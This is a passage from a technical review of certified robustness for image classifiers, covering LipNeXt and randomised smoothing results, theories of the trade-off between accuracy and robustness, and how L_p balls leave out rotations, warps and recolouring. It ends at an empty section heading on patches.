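Choosing the network with the best test score can inflate the reported accuracy. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy of 64.5%, the standard error is about 0.5 points. By a rough calculation, if 300 equally good networks had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.4 points more accurate than it is. The real effect is probably smaller because networks tend to fail on the same images. Randomness in training adds further variation. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks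 with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points, so they treat smaller differences from earlier results as ties.

To measure how much tuning on the test set had inflated the results, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, then measured the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, every front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all were. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images. Setting images aside also leaves fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, the L_infinity figures in the table are somewhat optimistic.

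### Larger networks and more data in L_2

The table gives Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network built from orthogonal matrices and shifts. The results show how model size and extra data affect clean and certified accuracy. The extra data are synthetic images generated by a diffusion model.

| Parameters | Extra data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
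|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, making the network four times larger raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small training set, which they say causes robust overfitting, where robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones. Adding synthetic images raised clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius, with a gain of 11.6 points at 108/255. Doubling the network's size again mainly improved clean accuracy.

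The usual trade-off also appears between architectures. AOL, an older Lipschitz network, reached 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 without extra data, more than either LipNeXt network in the first two rows, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

On ImageNet, which has far more training images than CIFAR-10, larger networks had higher clean and certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues made the layers four times wider in an experiment with 400 of the 1,000 classes, clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. On all 1,000 classes, they trained separate two-billion-parameter networks for radii of 0.14 and 1. Clean accuracy was 57.0% for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the larger.

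More data alone probably can't close the gap. Brau and colleagues cite a study by Prach and Lampert that found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

### What more noise costs

In randomised smoothing, the noise level σ controls the trade-off between certified radius and accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues instead combined two ready-made networks, using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image and an ordinary classifier to label the result.

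Sun and colleagues measured this design on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy at several L_2 radii.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 19.5% | 11.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros appear because even 10,000 unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Below those limits, extra noise often only lowers accuracy. The classifier with σ = 1 does worse than the one with σ = 0.5 at every listed radius up to 1.5. Its only advantage is that it certifies a few images at larger radii, and it loses 25 points of clean accuracy to do so. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 74.4% to 56.0% and raised certified accuracy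 at radius 2 from zero to 24.0%.

Adding a diffusion model to smoothing clearly improved both clean and certified accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists plain smoothing on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 at 75.3% clean accuracy and 43.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With a diffusion model, the figures are 86.6% and 57.0%.

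Progress since then is less clear. The dual method of Sun and colleagues, which chooses σ separately for each image, raises certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet to 48.0%, from 41.0% for an earlier method of the same kind, a relative gain of 17%. But the 2022 design with a fixed σ of 0.5 reaches 52.4% at that radius and also beats the dual method at radii 0.5 and 1.5. The dual method does better at radius 2, where it still certifies 17.0% and the fixed-σ design certifies nothing.

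Dhar and colleagues report much higher figures on CIFAR-10 for their own method, including 85.4% clean accuracy and 36.5% certified accuracy at radius 1 with σ = 0.25. However, their proof has a gap. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of each block by 2 and concludes that a stack of blocks also has a constant of at most 2, but two blocks that each double a distance multiply it by 4. The ordinary smoothing formula can't certify radius 1 either, because at σ = 0.25 even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 0.95. Until someone repairs the proof, these figures do not count as certified accuracy.

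### Why the rows are hard to compare

A certified accuracy applies only to its own dataset, norm and radius. MNIST has by far the largest L_infinity radius in the first table and also the highest certified accuracy. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme would undo most changes of 0.3. Rounding would not work for CIFAR-10 photographs, because their pixels take many values in between.

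Radii in different norms are even easier to misread. An L_2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each number by only 0.65/255, whereas an L_infinity radius of 8/255 allows every number to change by 8/255 at once. LipNeXt's 81.7% at L_2 36/255 is therefore not evidence that it would do better than MTL-IBP at L_infinity 8/255.

Converting L_2 certificates to L_infinity allows a few fair comparisons. The L_2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the L_infinity ball of radius 1.95/255. The smaller LipNeXt network, trained without extra data, therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 45.9% at that L_infinity radius, with 81.5% clean accuracy. SABR has almost the same clean accuracy and certifies 64.1% at the slightly larger radius of 2/255. Training directly for L_infinity is clearly better if L_infinity is the threat.

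Smoothing and LipNeXt can be compared directly because both certify L_2 balls. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing with a diffusion model has 74.4% clean and 52.4% certified accuracy, while LipNeXt has 41.0% and 22.4%. But smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee and needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image in this test, whereas LipNeXt gives a deterministic guarantee after a single pass. Hu and colleagues say that most smoothing experiments use no more than 1,000 test images because of the computing time.

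On CIFAR-10 the two are closer. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at radius 0.42. The smoothed classifier certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 57.0% at 0.42, because certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. LipNeXt's clean accuracy, however, is six percentage points higher.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained models

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 45 points higher than a network certified at 8/255, partly because the certified network, CNN7, is small. Size does not explain most of the gap, since an ordinary ResNet-18, a standard network of modest size, scores 93.0% in Bunzel's list, about 39 points higher than the certified network.

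Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy much less. Bunzel compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with ordinary ones. On average, their clean accuracy was 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust models averaged 93.7% clean accuracy. The average gap to a similar architecture was larger on harder datasets, at 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

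Adversarially trained models also do far better under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three points above the previous record. Bunzel lists a newer model, MeanSparse, at 75.28%, which raises the record by about one point. Brau and colleagues still cite the 74% result as the record, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts that network first on the RobustBench leaderboard.

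These are empirical accuracies, and a better attack could lower them. The certified networks at 8/255 have proofs for about 35% of images, but known attacks reduce the accuracy of the retrained ones to 39% or less. If AutoAttack is even roughly accurate, networks trained for certification are much less robust than the best adversarially trained ones, although their robustness is easier to prove.

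Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far adversarial training could go with more computing power. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing power, the fitted formula levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack.

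Getting near that plateau would be impractical. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and needed more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments it was based on and assumes that training methods don't improve. Even so, further progress needs new methods as well as more computing power.

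Human performance also seems to level off near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about a tenth of all attacked test images no longer fit their original labels. If so, even a perfect classifier could not reach 100% certified accuracy at this radius, because some of the balls contain images that people would label differently.

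## Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Nobody has shown that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, at least at the radii researchers usually certify. Some of the loss may come from the data, if an attacker can erase the patterns that make a classifier accurate. No training method could recover that part. The rest may come from too few training images, networks that are too small, or proof methods that work only on restricted networks.

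### An example where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

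With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an L_infinity radius of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and classifying by their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature stays informative, because a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

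Other classifiers can do better than the average, but only by giving up clean accuracy. Consider any classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

- On unattacked inputs, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases.
- On attacked inputs, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, while the weak features look like those of the wrong class. These inputs have the same distribution as the 5% above, so the classifier again follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. That gives a robust accuracy of 95% × 1/5 = 19%.
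- In the other 5% of attacked inputs, all the features indicate the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by rejecting all its evidence, which would cost it far more clean accuracy.

If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is at most δ, the robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data would not change this, because the bound applies to every possible classifier. The conflict disappears if the strong feature is always right.

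Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gave no weight to pixels below a threshold correlation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the strongly correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Natural error and boundary error

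An attack within radius epsilon can succeed for two reasons. Either the classifier already gets the unperturbed input wrong, or it gets it right but the input lies within epsilon of the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore write

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

One example of the trade-off has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate between stripes of width epsilon. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and makes no natural errors, but every input is within epsilon of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

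The TRADES training method minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how much the model's scores change inside the ball, with an adjustable weight on the penalty. It reached about 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for the best earlier defence that Athalye and colleagues had tested.

The equation does not imply a trade-off, since both terms can be zero, but it does show which kind of error makes certified networks less accurate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the most robust adversarially trained model in Bunzel's list has a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of at least 18.3%. The MTL-IBP network with 35.3% certified accuracy has a boundary error of at most 18.9% and a natural error of 45.8%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two models.

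### Do the classes overlap?

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve on a distribution, and it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use it to derive an upper bound on robust accuracy. A classifier that is right everywhere in a ball around an input is also right at a random point in that ball, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs. Random perturbation can make the classes overlap more, so the Bayes error stays the same or rises. On two artificial datasets, perturbation within an L_infinity radius of 0.15 raised it from 8.5% to 9.2% and from 5.4% to 9.7%.

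Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only three points above the best result so far, but their formula does not give a valid upper limit. It finds the best classifier for the blurred data and counts every input within epsilon of that classifier's boundary as an error. A robust classifier can have a different boundary, so the figure does not show that certified training at this radius has little room left to improve.

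Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a line of length 10, epsilon is 1, and class A occupies a stretch of length 1.5 in the middle, with class B on the rest. The formula counts the whole stretch and one unit on each side as lost, which gives a limit of 65% on robust accuracy. A classifier that always answers "B" has 85% robust accuracy.

The estimate of the data's distribution is also uncertain. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which spreads a small cloud of probability around each known image. With only a few thousand images per class in 3,072 dimensions, much of the overlap between classes may come from these clouds rather than from the data. Adversarially trained networks also keep 75% accuracy under attack at 8/255, four times the radius used for the 67.49% limit. The limit can be correct only if the attacks miss many adversarial examples.

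A weaker robustness requirement would loosen any such limit on accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that must be correct only on most of the ball around each input, and relates their minimum error to the Bayes error when classifiers must be correct on all of a much smaller ball.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gap between classes in four datasets as the smallest L_infinity distance between images with different labels. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

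| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Radius tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the radius, so balls around images with different labels don't overlap.

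If the classes in a distribution are all at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. For each class i, let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the smallest value. At a natural image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so f_y is still the smallest. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

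Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic, and that the example of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to real images because its classes overlap. But distances in a finite dataset can't establish this. Suppose we draw 60,000 inputs from that example, using 10,000 weak features. Any two inputs are almost certain to differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the attacker's radius. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on new inputs.

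Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distribution. Zhang and Sun object that photographs lose information, and point out that in one study people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images.

Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists, since people recognise most images and small perturbations hardly affect their judgement. It does not show whether such a classifier could be as accurate as the best machines. Tsipras and colleagues note that machines outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

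### Why existence does not help training

The classifier in the existence proof needs the distance from an input to every image that a class could contain. A training algorithm has only a sample of those images, and learning a robust classifier can require a much larger sample than learning an accurate one. In the artificial example mentioned earlier, a single data point is enough for an accurate classifier, but Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that the number of points needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

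Prach and Lampert found a much larger difference in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). In their example, every feature except the last is 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary hidden rule turns these features into a label. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign equals the label. An ordinary classifier can predict the label from that sign alone, but an attacker can erase the sign, so a robust classifier has to learn the hidden rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, examples of some feature combinations give no information about the labels of others.

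With 23 features there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and any method can only guess on the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, the method's robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%. Unlike in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a perfect robust classifier exists here, and training on enough data would find it.

To see whether real images have a similar structure, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 into its principal components, which are directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz network on images that kept only some of these directions. They measured certified accuracy at an L_2 radius of 36/255.

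| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The third row shows that directions with 2% of the variance are enough for 85% clean accuracy but useless for certification, like the weak features in the example. But the second row shows that a network that doesn't use these directions loses only three points of clean accuracy.

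Prach and Lampert also found that longer training on the same images helped less and less, unlike adding more data, which gave a steady gain. They estimate that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, would need at least 10^31 training images to have one within an L_2 distance of about 1 from the image being classified.

Adversarial training also generalises poorly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, it reached 93% accuracy under attack on training images but only 44% on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised TRADES's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged. With standard adversarial training, dropout slightly improved clean accuracy but not robustness.

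Unlabelled images could supply some of the missing data. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues proposed using an ordinary network to label them and then training a robust network on those labels. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only labelled data, and it did not close the gap.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. A shortage of data alone does not easily explain this result. More images helped the ordinary classifier more, as one would expect if it can use features that the robust one has to ignore.

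### Does robustness need larger networks?

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy data with a smooth function takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but a fit with a small Lipschitz constant needs about n times the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million parameters. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the theorem leaves constants open and assumes that the network fits the noise in the labels.

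In practice, much smaller networks can fit the existing training images robustly. Prach and Lampert trained a Lipschitz network to almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, even at an L_2 radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images. They also trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The restricted architecture therefore did not cause the drop in clean accuracy.

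A network may still need extra capacity to make its robustness provable. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) explains this with a boundary that has a corner. Suppose the score is max(x_1, x_2) and the boundary is where it equals zero. The score's Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certificate covers every point where the score is at least epsilon in absolute value. The point (0.8 epsilon, 0.8 epsilon) is not certified because its score is only 0.8 epsilon, although the nearest point of the boundary, the corner, is 1.13 epsilon away. The truly robust region has a rounded edge there, while the certified region has a square one.

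The problem grows quickly with dimension. If a cube of width epsilon touches such a corner on its outer side, the certificate covers none of the cube's interior. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube really is within epsilon of the boundary, but in ten dimensions only 0.25% is.

A network whose decision boundary is made of straight pieces can approximate the rounded edge with many short ones. In Leino's two-dimensional test, two hidden units were enough to represent a boundary that left every data point robust, but training needed 200 to certify nearly all of them. Smaller networks flattened the corner, which made the boundary less accurate.

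Smooth activation functions would avoid the problem, and Leino proves that a Lipschitz certificate can be exact for any boundary if the score can be any Lipschitz function. Randomised smoothing rounds the corners by averaging, which may help explain its higher certified accuracy. But the 100-fold figure comes from one artificial dataset, so it is weak evidence about image networks.

### How intervals change the decision regions

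IBP restricts a network more severely. An earlier theorem had shown that networks with useful interval bounds can approximate any continuous function. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) then proved that this flexibility is limited, even for three points on a line.

Put the points at −2, 0 and 2, with labels B, A and B. The following margin is positive where the classifier answers "A":

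m(x) = w − relu(x) − relu(−x).

This equals w − |x|, so the region for A runs from −w to w. With w = 1, the classifier is robust at every radius below 1 around all three points. At radius α around 0, each relu term ranges from 0 to α, and the IBP bound is computed as if both could reach α at once, so a certificate requires w > 2α. Around 2, one term is always zero and the bound is exact, so a certificate requires w < 2 − α. A single w can meet both conditions only if α is below 2/3.

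At α = 0.6, w must lie between 1.2 and 1.4. An input at 1.1 is closer to 2 than to 0, but the certified network labels it A. At a radius above 2/3, a network of this form cannot certify all three points. If it does not have to certify the middle one, it can label every input B. Training with a heavy IBP loss can therefore distort or remove a region, even where a robust classifier would have kept it.

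A different network could do better on these points, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any depth lets IBP certify every radius below 1. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. IBP cannot certify any of them at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. Each change of label needs more units whose effects cancel, but IBP adds up the widths of their intervals.

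Mirman and colleagues see these results as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks, but the results explain little of it directly. The theorem for deep networks concerns balls that almost touch, but on CIFAR-10 the distances measured by Yang and colleagues correspond to an α of about 0.3 at the usual radius. The theorem for small α covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the networks in use have several.

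Experiments by Kaulen and colleagues show that the strength of the IBP loss matters. To train their best IBP networks, they gave the ordinary loss more weight, and for longer, than earlier researchers had. In SABR, the size of the box strongly affected the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

### How noise changes the decision regions

Randomised smoothing distorts decision regions because it labels each input by a majority vote over noisy copies. Suppose the base classifier labels inputs between −w and w as A and all others as B. At the centre, the share of noisy copies labelled A is 2Φ(w/σ) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. This share is above one half only if w is more than 0.67σ, so the vote removes any region with a smaller half-width.

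In high dimensions, even a region that looks large can disappear. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, so a ball-shaped region needs a radius of about that size to win the vote at its own centre. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this radius is 13.9, while the certified radii are below 1. Only regions that extend far in most directions survive. Training on noisy images helps produce such regions, but it can't restore details that the noise has hidden.

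### How much each cause explains

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without extra training data, the ordinary network of Yang and colleagues has 93.8% clean accuracy, TRADES has 84.5%, and MTL-IBP has 54.2%. So training for robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points, and training for provable robustness lowers it by about another 30. These estimates are rough because the architectures differ.

Losing the additional 30 points of clean accuracy does not make the network more robust, since certified networks also do worse under attack than adversarially trained ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise reports that even the best certified models have worse trade-offs than adversarially trained models.

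Most of this loss of clean accuracy arises during training, because even a perfect verifier would add at most six percentage points of certified accuracy at this radius. Researchers have not yet separated the effect of loose bounds from that of poor optimisation. The search by Kaulen and colleagues showed that some of the reported loss came only from poor tuning.

Loose proofs do not fully explain the loss of clean accuracy, though. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) studies classifiers made of many small decision trees, where the bound on robust error is often nearly exact. The classifiers' clean accuracy still fell as the radius grew on almost every dataset.

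More data and larger networks recover much of the loss at small radii. LipNeXt gained eleven points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both, about eight from the larger networks and three from the synthetic images. The images contributed more than half of the gain in certified accuracy at an L_2 radius of 36/255.

Nobody has measured how much an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness lowers clean accuracy on real images, but results from adversarial training suggest an upper limit. At 8/255, the ten most robust adversarially trained models average only about six points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier. If their measured robustness is even roughly right, a conflict in the data can explain at most about six of the 45 points that separate the certified network from the best ordinary classifier. The conflict could reduce accuracy more for a classifier that is much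 more robust than any of these.

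## Which changes to an input does an L_p ball leave out?

An L_p ball leaves out most changes that move, recolour or cover part of a picture, including many that people barely notice. Such changes can alter thousands of pixel values, or a few values by a large amount, and still leave the subject recognisable. A certificate for the ball does not cover these changes, so a verifier could certify a photograph as a dog and a slightly rotated copy as a cat.

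### How pixel distance and meaning come apart

Suppose a 32 by 32 greyscale image is black on one side and white on the other, and is shifted sideways by one pixel. The vertical edge moves by one column, so 32 pixels flip between black and white and the other 992 stay the same. Each flip is a change of 1, so the L_infinity distance is 1 and the L_2 distance is √32, or about 5.7. Both are far larger than the usual CIFAR-10 radii, which are 8/255 (about 0.031) for L_infinity and 0.5 for L_2.

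The table compares this shift with other changes to the same image. In a shift of less than one pixel, each new pixel value is a weighted average of neighbouring old values.

| Change | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Flip 32 scattered pixels | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Change every pixel by 8/255 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Shift by half a pixel | 16 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
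| Shift by 3% of a pixel | 1 | 0.18 | 0.031 |

The shift and the scattered specks are equally far from the original in every L_p norm, because these norms don't depend on where the changes are. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) objects that the norms treat all pixels alike, although pixels along edges matter more to people. For this image, the usual L_infinity ball contains only shifts of up to about 3% of a pixel, and the L_2 ball only those of up to 9%.

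Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can produce a copy that is far from the original in L_p distance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, report the distances between two small photographs and their slightly rotated or shifted copies. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers that make up each photograph changed, the L_2 distance was at least 15.8, and the L_infinity distance was at least 0.87.

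Two images with different meanings can be closer in L_2 than two with the same meaning. Ian Goodfellow's lecture slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), include an MNIST 7 and 9 that are 3.21 apart in L_2. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3, a common L_infinity radius for MNIST, produces a noisy copy that is 8.4 from the original in L_2. L_infinity ranks the two correctly, since the noisy copy is 0.3 from the original 7 and the 9 is 0.996 from it.

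### What people see inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether images close to the original keep their label. They asked 399 people to label unaltered images, images from an ordinary attack on a network, and images designed to mislead people as well as the network. For L_0, which counts altered pixels, a team member edited the digits by hand. For the other norms, they used an algorithm to search for misleading images at a fixed distance from the original. The table shows how often people chose the right label.

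| Dataset | Distance from the original | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L_0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 distances are 12 times the customary radius for L_2 and about 3 times the customary radius for L_infinity. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller distances. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their labels, so changes within the customary ball usually, but not always, preserve the original label.

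A different similarity measure does not automatically solve the problem. SSIM, a standard measure of image quality, equals 1 for identical images. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM was only 0.36 between an image of a horse and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another actor's face.

### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction (three pixels for CIFAR-10). They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift per image and counted an error if the network misclassified any of them.

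| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random combination | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | adversarial, L_infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, L_infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst of ten combinations | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
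| ImageNet | worst of ten combinations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, L_infinity training gave convolutional networks of the late 2010s little protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it made them much more vulnerable. With shifts alone, the ordinary MNIST network kept 89.8% accuracy, while the L_infinity-trained one kept 34.1%. These results don't show how the vision models of 2026 would do.

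Rotating a picture can push its corners out of the frame, so some of the errors might come from lost content. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing CIFAR-10 images on a larger black canvas that kept the whole picture in view, but accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

Gradient attacks, which work well inside L_p balls, did poorly here. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy against gradient steps, but only 20.1% against the worst of ten random combinations of angle and shift. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient search gets stuck on them. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, so it can search a grid instead, which is impossible for 3,072 separate pixel values. Even a grid search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an angle between two grid points may fool the network when no grid point does.

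The networks in the "worst of ten" rows were trained on whichever of ten random combinations of rotation and shift gave the highest loss, which is a rough form of robust optimisation. Adding a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of each input raised accuracy on the grid to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Combining rotations and shifts with L_infinity noise lowered accuracy more than either did alone, and the two effects roughly added up.

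### Warping and recolouring

A warp gives each pixel its own small displacement. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues introduced an attack that searches for a warp that fools the network, penalising local distortion instead of limiting L_p distance. People judged the warped images closer to the originals than images from two L_p attacks, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the attack mostly rearranges nearby pixels where colours change sharply, rather than bending whole shapes. Where colours change sharply, a tiny displacement can change pixel values a great deal.

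In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran shifted hue and saturation by the same amount in every pixel and left brightness unchanged. The L_p size of such a shift depends on the picture. Shifting the hue of a grey pixel doesn't change it, but turning pure red towards yellow by 2 degrees on the 360-degree colour wheel raises the green value by 0.033, enough to leave the ball of radius 8/255.

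Recolouring usually preserves the label, as it does for a car, but a lemon turned green may look like a lime. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends the recolouring attack to changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, limits each change separately, and combines the changes.

### Patches and stickers

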